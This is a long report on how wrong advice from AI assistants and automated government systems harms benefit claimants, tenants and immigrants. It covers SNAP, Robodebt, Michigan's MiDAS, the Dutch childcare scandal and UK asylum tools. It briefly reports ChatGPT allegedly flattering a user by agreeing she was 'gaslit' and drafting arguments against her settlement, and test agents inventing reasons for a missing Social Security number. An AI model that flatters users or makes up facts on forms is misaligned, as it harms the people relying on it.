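People slightly preferred ChatGPT's advice, but only when they didn't know who had written it. Someone who opens ChatGPT does know, so the middle row is closest to real use. In that condition, people had no clear preference, but the label didn't put them off either. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart. They had a 59% chance of ranking a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than one of ChatGPT's, compared with 50% for guessing.

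Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was correct, but one of their cases shows how a wrong answer could do harm. A council refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT advised the homeowner to comply. A lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no permission and can be any material or color, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. ChatGPT's answer looks careful because it cites two Acts of Parliament and recommends a specialist.

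ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Readers with low literacy might be impressed too, or might give up on the answer. The study can't show which, because it recruited fluent English speakers online. It also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a real eviction notice.

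### When a capable model doesn't help its users

A model that does well on its own may still fail to help the person using it. The best evidence comes from a randomized medical study by Bean and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, the researchers gave nearly 1,300 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a headache after a night of drinking. They assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used search engines. People with a chatbot identified the health problem only about a third of the time and chose the right course of action about 45% of the time. The control group did just as well, even though models like these score extremely well on medical tests.

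Small changes in wording sometimes led to very different health advice, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Users also have to interpret the advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) found through interviews that people tend to use self-triage tools to gather information but make the final decision themselves.

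But some of the failures come from the models themselves. A review of earlier studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), found that models working alone were right about whether and where to seek care between 58% and 76% of the time, compared with between 47% and 62% for laypeople without them. High scores on medical exams can therefore overstate how well a model answers questions about what to do next.

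Bean's study tested three models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones. A newer product, ChatGPT Health, has done badly in a different kind of test, which used written cases and no human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites research in which the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

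The medical results may not carry over to benefits or court cases. A tenant can photograph her eviction notice and let the assistant read the date, whereas a patient has to describe a pain. Search engines were also a strong alternative to AI assistants in the medical study, because the web has plenty of health information. They would be less useful for learning how to rebook a missed SNAP interview, which state websites often don't explain. On the other hand, most people know roughly what a hangover feels like and can reject absurd advice about one, but few have a similar sense of how a court deadline works.

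### Education, literacy and language

No study seems to have compared how often people with high and low literacy, or with good and limited English, accept wrong answers from an AI assistant. Yazan and colleagues recorded education but left it out of their analysis, and two-thirds of their participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The claim that people with low literacy catch fewer mistakes is therefore inferred, mainly from how they search websites.

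Studies of experts in other fields provide a rough comparison. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and ordinary online participants AI suggestions about teaching decisions. When the AI gave only a label and that label was wrong, tutors got the answer wrong 66% of the time and the other participants 76%. Expertise helped, but much less than one might hope. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar weakness in doctors.

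The gap was much larger in the invented example of Ray and Dana, where Ray acted on 80% of wrong answers and Dana on 50%. If Dana acted on 70% of them, Ray's risk of a lasting mistake would be about 2.3 times hers instead of 3.2 times. Most of the remaining difference would come from Dana's better chance of correcting the mistake later.

Familiarity with chatbots may matter more than schooling. In Yazan's experiment, people who rated themselves as knowing more about AI did better when the chatbot was wrong. However, people who felt familiar with a question's topic did worse, perhaps because a plausible answer fitted what they half remembered. A long-time SNAP recipient could likewise accept a wrong answer because it matches a rule that has since changed.

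Limited English can also make an answer hard to check. A Chinese-speaking nurse can ask in Chinese and notice if the answer contradicts itself, but she may not be able to check it against an official page that is only in English. She could ask the assistant to translate the page, but a mistranslation could hide the error she was looking for.

### Ignoring a correct answer

Distrust can also cost people money. The 2004 research showed that many eligible people think they don't qualify for SNAP. If an assistant correctly tells one of them that she probably qualifies and she doesn't believe it, she loses benefits she was due. One of Jo's participants feared that AI would be more likely to deny people, and another expected it to handle the same information "in a more stupid way" than a caseworker. Poorer people may be especially wary. In the law firm's survey described earlier, they were more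 likely than the highest earners to reject AI for legal tasks.

Nobody has measured how many claimants lose benefits this way, but experiments show the same behavior in other settings. Yazan's participants often rejected correct answers because they assumed the question was too hard for the chatbot. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzed 315 conversations that students had with ChatGPT during quizzes. In 14.6% of them, students ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly. In another 20.9%, they followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong. Similarly, a SNAP applicant could learn that she needs proof of income and then send the wrong pay stubs.

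Whether doubt helps depends on what the person does next. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ray asks 100 questions and the assistant gets 80 right. If he accepts every answer, he ends up with 20 wrong ones. Now suppose he rejects 10 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. If he guesses on those 30 and is right half the time, he ends up with 25 wrong answers, more than if he had accepted them all. If he can reach a caseworker who is right 90% of the time, he ends up with 13. Rejecting those answers helps only if the source he turns to is right more than two-thirds of the time, because two-thirds of the answers he rejected were correct.

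## What a wrong answer costs, and who has to pay

In the invented example of Ray and Dana, a lasting mistake cost $300. Real mistakes can make someone lose a few weeks of food benefits, or the right to live in the United States.

Only some of these losses are reversible. Appeals exist mainly to correct an agency or court that got a case wrong. When someone acts on bad advice from an AI assistant, an appeal may have little to correct because the agency did nothing wrong. It may have closed the case because the person missed an interview, or it may never have heard from them at all.

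### Wrongly deciding not to apply

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells Elena, a retired cleaner, that her pension is too high for SNAP, so she doesn't apply. In a trial of SNAP outreach, the older people who enrolled were eligible for an average of $1,300 a year, according to Benefits Data Trust's *SNAP Take-up and Targeting*. At that rate, Elena would lose about $108 a month until she discovered the mistake.

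*Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) also shows how much it matters whether people think they qualify. The trial followed 30,000 older people who weren't on SNAP but probably qualified. Over nine months, 6% of the control group enrolled, compared with 11% of people who were told they probably qualified and 18% of people who were also offered help with the application. Wrongly telling people that they don't qualify presumably keeps some of them from enrolling. The effect is probably larger for someone like Elena, who was interested enough to ask.

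Elena can apply later, but she can't recover the months she missed, because SNAP generally pays nothing for the time before an application. *Restoration of lost benefits*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires states to restore benefits that a household lost through the state's error, usually for up to 12 months, but a mistake by ChatGPT isn't the state's error. Even if the state's own chatbot had misled her, she would have trouble, because states count the loss from a wrongful denial starting with the month of application, and Elena never applied.

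She would be in a much stronger position if she had applied and the state had wrongly turned her down. She could then ask for a hearing, and if she won, the state would owe her benefits for the months she had missed. Applying takes time, but it is the safer choice for most people who are unsure whether they qualify, because a wrong refusal is easier to reverse than a decision not to apply. Some immigrants should get legal advice first, because claiming certain benefits can affect an immigration application.

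### Missing a renewal interview

*Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) examines SNAP renewals in San Francisco, where the agency gave some households interview dates early in the month and others near the end. Households with late dates had less time to reschedule a missed interview. Late dates cut successful renewals by 22%, so some of the households that failed to renew were still eligible. Those that dropped out because of a late date were as needy as the average participant.

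Those households lost an average of $600 in benefits over the next year, according to the working-paper version of Homonoff and Somerville. Losses varied widely, because most households got back on SNAP quickly while a quarter stayed off for more than a year. If the first group lost one month of benefits and the second lost all 12, for example, a $600 average would mean that three-quarters of the households lost $160 each and the rest lost $1,920 each.

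Some of the households that stayed off benefits may have found better-paid work. Others may not have realized how easily they could return. Under federal rules, a household that completes the missing step within 30 days after its benefits end can usually have its case reopened, with benefits starting the day it completes the step. An assistant that explained this could keep a family from losing months of benefits. An appeal would help only if the agency was at fault, for example because the caseworker never called at the agreed time.

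Agencies can also make the interview harder to miss. Homonoff suggested to the American Economic Association that they either add a grace period before benefits stop or give everyone 30 days after the interview date to finish the paperwork. In *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues tested a different remedy with 65,000 applicants in Los Angeles. Letting people start the interview themselves, when it suited them, raised approvals by six percentage points and doubled early approvals. Long-term participation rose by only a little over two points, so many of the extra approvals probably went to people who would have got SNAP later anyway, but the long-term gain didn't depend on giving anyone better advice.

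### Leaving out income

Suppose an assistant tells Luis that cash from a weekend job doesn't count, so he leaves $500 a month off his SNAP application. SNAP normally ignores 20% of earnings and cuts the benefit by about 30 cents for each remaining dollar. Reporting the job would have lowered his benefit by $120 a month, leaving other deductions aside. After ten months, he has received $1,200 too much.

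The state can demand more than that because the 20% allowance doesn't apply to earnings that a household failed to report on time, according to the State of Colorado's *Colorado SNAP Claims Handbook* (2025). Colorado would calculate an overpayment of $150 a month, or $1,500 in total. If Luis now receives $250 a month in SNAP, the state would keep 10%, or $25 a month, and he would need five years to repay the debt.

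The terms depend on who caused the overpayment. These are Colorado's:

| | Agency error | Household error | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A caseworker ignores a change that the household reported | The household misunderstands what it has to report | The household hides income on purpose |
| How far back the state can go | 12 months | 12 months | 6 years |
| Smallest debt it usually pursues | Over $200, or over $400 if the household has left SNAP | Over $200 | No minimum |
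| Monthly cut in benefits | 10% or $10, whichever is more | 10% or $10, whichever is more | 20% or $20, whichever is more |

An overpayment caused by an assistant's wrong answer would normally count as a household error, since that category covers honest misunderstandings. But a household can owe money even if it told the agency everything. The Connecticut Department of Social Services lists miscalculated benefits as an example of agency error, and the household still has to repay the overpayment.

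The Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims against households* (2011) makes an overpayment a federal debt. In Colorado, every adult in the household is liable for the full amount, so Luis's 19-year-old daughter could owe it too. Once the debt is more than 120 days overdue, the federal government can take the money from a tax refund or a Social Security payment. The state can reduce the debt of a household that can't afford to pay, but only if the household has left SNAP, because the monthly cut to a current recipient's benefits is already supposed to be affordable.

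If the state establishes that Luis hid the job on purpose, he also loses his own SNAP benefits for 12 months. A second violation carries a 24-month ban and a third a permanent one, according to the Missouri Department of Social Services' *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual*. New Hampshire DHHS's *Disqualification Periods* (2014) lists the maximum criminal penalty as a $250,000 fine and 20 years in prison, though Luis is very unlikely to face anything close to that.

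His defense is that he made an honest mistake, and a saved chat could help him prove it. The same chat could hurt him if it shows that he asked whether the office would find out. He may never get to explain, because people accused of fraud can waive their right to a hearing. In Colorado, a signed waiver is enough to establish the violation. Someone who has trouble reading could sign one without understanding that he was accepting the penalty.

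### Ticking the wrong box on an immigration form

The US government can deport a noncitizen who falsely claims to be a citizen for a purpose or benefit under federal or state law. The claim also generally makes that person permanently ineligible for a green card, and most applicants can't get a waiver.

The form can also be one for benefits, voter registration or a new job, since these ask about citizenship too. Every new employee in the United States fills in Form I-9, which has separate boxes for citizens, permanent residents and other people with permission to work. Suppose Amina, who has a work permit and an American husband, asks an AI agent to complete the form. It ticks the box for citizens, and she signs. When she later applies for a green card through her husband, an officer finds the form.

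Amina may not avoid deportation by showing that her mistake was honest. In *Matter of Zhang* (2019), the Board of Immigration Appeals, the country's highest immigration tribunal, decided that a false claim to citizenship can make someone deportable even if she didn't know it was false. Congress made an exception for some people who grew up in the United States with citizen parents and reasonably believed that they were citizens. Immigration officials may also disregard a false claim if the person corrects it promptly and before anyone challenges it, so Amina has a much better chance if she notices and corrects the box that week than if the officer notices it first. An appeal could succeed if she never made the claim, but not just because the penalty is out of proportion to the mistake.

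No published case seems to involve an AI assistant ticking this box. But the agents in Propel's SNAP test made up reasons for a missing Social Security number, and doing the same with a question about citizenship would be far more dangerous.

Even a very rare mistake can matter more than a common one if it costs this much. If losing the chance of a green card costs Amina $500,000 (an invented figure), a 1-in-1,000 chance of that mistake has an expected cost of $500, compared with $38.40 for one of Ray's questions. An error rate tolerable for questions about SNAP could be far too high for questions about citizenship.

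### Missing a court deadline or a hearing

In most US courts, a tenant with a default judgment against her can ask the judge to set it aside, but she usually needs both a good excuse and a real defense, such as the broken boiler. A judge may not accept a chatbot's wrong date as an excuse, since courts generally expect people without lawyers to meet the same deadlines as everyone else. She also has to act fast. If she asks before the eviction, she may keep her home. If the landlord has already rented it to someone else, winning may get her only a corrected record or some money.

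Missing an immigration hearing is worse. The judge must order an absent person removed if the government proves that she had proper notice and is deportable. She then has 180 days to ask the judge to reopen the case because of exceptional circumstances, such as a serious illness. She can ask at any time if she never received proper notice. Judges sometimes reopen a case because a lawyer gave the client the wrong date, but the same mistake by a chatbot would probably carry less weight. She is also barred for ten years from several other ways of staying in the country if the court had warned her aloud, in a language she understood, what would happen if she missed the hearing.

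### Who small obstacles stop

Some people get past an obstacle that makes others give up. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examines the closing of local Social Security Administration offices, where staff helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, and the number of recipients fell by 16%. The effects were largest for people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions.

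The closings also kept some people who would have qualified from getting benefits. Suppose 100 people used to apply and 50 of them got benefits. After the closing, 90 apply and 42 get benefits, so there are ten fewer applicants and eight fewer recipients. Either most of the people who gave up would have qualified, or some of those who still applied were turned down because nobody helped them with the form.

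Deshpande and Li measured education, which is only a rough guide to literacy, and they studied the loss of human help rather than bad advice. Their result still supports the idea that the same problem harms people with less schooling more. A wrong answer that takes Dana an afternoon on the phone to sort out could lead to Ray losing the benefit.

*Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. Dealing with the state takes planning, memory and concentration, all of which poverty, illness and old age can weaken. The people who most need help are therefore often the least able to do the paperwork. Because this explanation concerns mental capacity more than reading, it could apply to an educated person who is seriously ill as well as to someone with low literacy.

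But removing an obstacle doesn't always help the people it hurt most. In the outreach trial, the people who enrolled because of the information or the offer of help received lower benefits and were less sick than the average person who enrolled without either. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think the neediest people may face larger obstacles that the outreach didn't overcome. In the San Francisco renewal study, though, the households that lost benefits because of late interviews were about as needy as everyone else.

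An AI assistant could easily have the same limitation as the outreach. It might raise SNAP enrollment mainly among people who read well and only needed a push. That would be a gain, since those people qualify too. But a trial that reported only total enrollment could make the assistant seem to help people like Ray even if it had hardly reached them.

### When the government gives the wrong advice

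In the United States, the government rarely has to stand by what its own staff or chatbots tell people. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), local agents of a federal agency had told farmers in Idaho that their wheat was insurable. The agency's published regulations excluded most of it, because the farmers had replanted land where winter wheat had failed. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency didn't have to pay, because the regulations bound the farmers even if they had never read them.

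*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) resembles what happens with AI assistants because the advice was out of date. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him a rule that Congress had since tightened. He took extra work, earned too much and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows the government to pay only what Congress has authorized, even if an official gave wrong advice. An official chatbot that quoted an outdated age limit for SNAP would make the same kind of mistake, and a claimant who relied on it would probably have no better case than Richmond did.

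SNAP recipients have some protection. If a state's error deprived a household of benefits it qualified for, the state has to restore them. But if the error gave the household too much, the household usually has to repay the excess, even if it has already spent the money on food. So the government may have to pay people what they were due, but its wrong advice doesn't entitle them to more.

The UK has a similar rule for Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people. Since the Welfare Reform Act 2012, the government has been able to recover any overpayment, including one that officials caused. Under many older benefits, a claimant who had told the truth could usually keep the money.

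Officials can waive a Universal Credit debt, and courts sometimes block its recovery. In 2023 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in trying to recover more than £8,000 from a woman after officials had assured her she was entitled to the money. She had a record of those assurances and lawyers to bring the case. A claimant who got the same assurance in an online chat might have kept no copy, and may not know she can ask for a waiver.

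Official advice can also mislead people when it is too simple. The US law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call this "simplexity". Their paper *Simplexity* (2017) describes how US tax authorities explain complicated law in plain language as though it were simple. The explanation may promise a deduction that the law doesn't allow, or leave out an exception that would have saved the reader money. People who rely on the official explanation miss exceptions that people with good advisers learn about and use.

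AI assistants can pass on these simplifications. For example, one that repeated Alabama's page on simplified reporting would mislead the cashier whose hours were cut. But unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask about her age and hours and then explain the exception. If it did this reliably, it could give her some of the advice that other people pay for. Plain language would still matter, because an accurate page doesn't help Ray if he can't follow it.

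### When a company's chatbot gives the wrong advice

A company can sometimes be liable where a government wouldn't be. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, C$812.02 in total.

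Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the information was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the site against another.

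PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as the moment when the legal risk to companies became clear. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and a SNAP claimant would find it hard to repeat the result against OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Air Canada was selling Moffatt a ticket and knew its own fares. OpenAI doesn't run SNAP, and ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes, which makes it harder to argue that relying on its answer was reasonable. A chatbot on a state benefits website is more like Air Canada's, but then the rules that protect governments from lawsuits may apply.

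Moffatt's case took 15 months from the booking to the decision, and the evidence included a screenshot of the chat and months of emails. A household that lost $600 in SNAP benefits could need just as much persistence to recover a similar sum, and someone who finds it hard to write an email is less likely to try.

The main US case about legal advice from a chatbot was brought by the user's legal opponent. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim with Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up her right to sue. According to Nippon, she later uploaded her lawyer's emails to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslit". Nippon says ChatGPT agreed that she was, and that she then fired her lawyers and used it to try to reopen the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that she allegedly brought two lawsuits with more than 60 filings,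 including a fabricated citation. Nippon puts the cost of responding at $300,000, according to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*.

Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practicing law without a license, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT knew about the settlement but still drafted arguments against it. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practice law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*. If the court accepts that argument, the user and whoever has to answer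 a bad filing will continue to bear its cost.

The case was still pending in October. Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by saying both that ChatGPT improves access to justice and that it lacks the knowledge and intent to do wrong. But both claims could be true, since a self-help law book can be useful without knowing or intending anything. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product even if ChatGPT is only a tool. Nippon may still lose on a narrower point, because it relied on the Illinois law for unlicensed individuals instead of the separate law against corporations practicing law, which Kalish considers the obvious one to use.

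The result could affect many people, since two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants. But a win for Nippon wouldn't compensate people who follow bad legal advice from ChatGPT. Any damages would go to Nippon, and Dela Torre would get nothing for the lawyers she fired or the months she spent on the case. OpenAI might also respond by making ChatGPT refuse more legal questions. That would mostly hurt people without lawyers, such as a tenant who might have no other way to get her eviction notice explained.

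Users have also begun to sue. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults. Lawsuits are expensive, so they can be worthwhile after a severe injury but usually not over a few hundred dollars in lost benefits. State attorneys general can act for many people with small losses, so their consumer protection suits may help benefit claimants more than individual lawsuits would.

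New York lawmakers have considered making such suits easier. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) reports that Senate Bill 7263 would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that only licensed professionals may give, including legal advice, and would let users sue. Telling users that the chatbot isn't human wouldn't remove the liability, according to JD Supra's reprint of the article. The bill covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot but exempts developers that only license the technology to others. A legal aid charity that built an assistant on a licensed model could therefore be liable for the assistant's mistakes, while the model's developer would not be. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and lists no floor vote.

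The legislature almost unanimously passed a milder bill that would have required AI platforms to display a clear notice that their output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, saying it was too broad and might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic content. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that ChatGPT already shows such a notice, while Grok, the chatbot on X, has one only in its terms of service.

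A warning might not have changed much for claimants. Half of the SNAP applicants in Jo's study accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them, despite a similar warning. A warning could help the company more than the user, because someone who ignored it would find it harder to convince a court that relying on the answer was reasonable.

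## What failed automated decisions by governments show

A government decision that a claimant owes money takes effect whether or not she believes it, whereas she can ignore a wrong answer from ChatGPT. Several governments have let software make or shape such decisions, and some of these systems made the same mistake about tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The three best-known cases, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, predate ChatGPT and didn't involve language models, so they don't show how often assistants are wrong. But inquiries and courts have examined who got mistakes corrected and how long it took, which nobody has yet done for users of AI assistants.

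### Robodebt's averaged incomes

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt, which compared benefit records with tax records to find overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 in that fortnight.

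| Per fortnight (invented benefit rules) | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she earned according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not on benefits | A$75 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$425 |

Mia reported her earnings correctly and received the right benefit. The average makes it look as though she hid A$1,000 a fortnight, so the government bills her for 13 × A$425, or A$5,525.

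Averaging works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analyzed government data for the official inquiry, found that almost no recipients who earned income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many were on benefits for only part of the year, as Mia was.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from roughly 433,000 people, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 (88%) of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

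In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

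### Why people paid debts they didn't owe

To clear her debt, Mia would have needed payslips or bank statements showing when she earned the money, perhaps from several years earlier. Some people couldn't reply to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help. But it was inconsistent in marking their records, and the markers often lapsed. No published figure seems to show how many people who paid had low literacy or limited English.

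People could win on appeal, but a win helped only the person who appealed. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so Mia couldn't easily have learned that other people had successfully challenged the same kind of debt.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. A class action led to a first settlement of A$112 million, on top of the withdrawn debts and refunds (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024. Justice Beach approved a second settlement in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

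About 125,000 people will share A$475 million in compensation, an average of A$3,800 each. The government expected to pay them before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That is 11 years after the first people got their letters. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure appears to include the A$1.763 billion in debts that it should never have claimed.

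People had to register by March 6, 2026 to get any of the new compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The 125,000 who registered are about 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Some of the others may have been ineligible or decided the money wasn't worth the trouble. But a person who couldn't deal with the original debt letter could easily miss the settlement letter too. The earlier refunds reached far more people because the government had committed to finding and repaying them itself.

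### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two didn't match. A claimant who didn't answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud even if no staff member had looked at the case.

Claimants who later sued said that MiDAS also averaged earnings. If an employer reported paying someone $6,500 in a quarter, MiDAS could spread it over 13 weeks at $500 a week, including weeks after the person had lost the job, which made it look as though they had hidden wages while claiming benefits. The same mistake produced Mia's debt, but in Michigan it led to an accusation of fraud as well as a bill.

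People usually had to repay the overpayment and a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest. Someone accused of wrongly taking $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people and that some faced fines as high as $100,000.

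That count probably comes from the agency's first review, which found that 93% of 22,427 fraud findings were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong. The agency also checked 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong, which is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviews don't show how much the staff helped.

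Many people didn't contest the findings because they didn't know about them. MiDAS sent questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, after the normal deadline for an appeal had passed.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. Claimants also sued, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. That year the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

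The Michigan claimants did better than Charles Richmond, the retired Navy welder, because they wanted compensation for money the state had taken without a fair process, while he wanted a payment the law didn't allow.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the main cause of the harm was a harsh reading of the law. Parents received a benefit toward the cost of childcare and had to pay the rest themselves. If the tax authority found that a parent hadn't paid a small part of her share, or couldn't prove she had, it often demanded back the whole year's benefit.

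Suppose Fatma's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000. She can prove she paid €1,800 of her €2,000 share. The missing €200 is one-sixtieth of the total cost, so a proportionate penalty would be one-sixtieth of the benefit, or €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €10,000. The tax authority also refused payment plans to parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

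A software model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's risk factors, whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, was unlawful and discriminatory. Dutch news outlets reported in 2021 that low income had also raised a person's score. The model therefore directed more checks at immigrants and poorer families, for whom a small paperwork error could be ruinous.

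But staff also selected families without the model. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of several hundred families because they suspected fraud at the childminding agency the families used. The national ombudsman criticized this in 2017. Removing the model would have made the selection fairer, but Fatma would still have owed €10,000 if an official had chosen her file.

Parents who challenged decisions faced obstacles that better literacy wouldn't have removed. The tax authority often didn't explain which document was missing, and it took a long time to deal with objections. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents could do everything correctly and still lose. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticized the courts as well as the government and parliament.

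The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 and promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. By 2025 it had recognized more than 40,000 of them and was still working through claims.

### AI summaries in UK asylum cases

Governments now use language models in some of the same kinds of work. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model more than two years old. Caseworkers still make the decision, but one tool summarizes interview transcripts for them and the other answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country.

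The best account of how these tools are working is *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that wants to ban AI from immigration decisions. The group based it on ministers' letters and answers to Parliament, and on freedom of information requests. It found that Home Office experts had checked just 0.3% of the interview summaries generated between April and July, and that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it uses AI to summarize their cases.

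EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the experts checked 203 summaries, against an estimated 70,000 cases. Even if that estimate were three times too high, they would have checked fewer than 1%.

Experts reviewed a sample of 203 of the 70,000 summaries, which is enough to give a rough error rate if they chose it at random. They failed 22% of the sample at a first review. At a second stage they examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. If the sample was typical, roughly 10,000 to 15,000 of the 70,000 summaries were unfit for use. These totals are very rough because it is unclear what standard the experts used to fail a summary or how they chose the 56.

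Checking a small share of the summaries can warn the Home Office that something is wrong, but it protects only the applicants whose summaries are checked. Everyone else depends on a caseworker noticing that the summary differs from the transcript. An applicant who doesn't know that a summary exists has no reason to look for errors in it.

Ministers have cited pilot tests to defend the tools. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, the minister Alex Norris (2026) said the summary pilot had 334 cases in the test group and 95 in a comparison group. EIN reported that, according to the Home Office, the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case and neither tool seemed to affect the quality of decisions.

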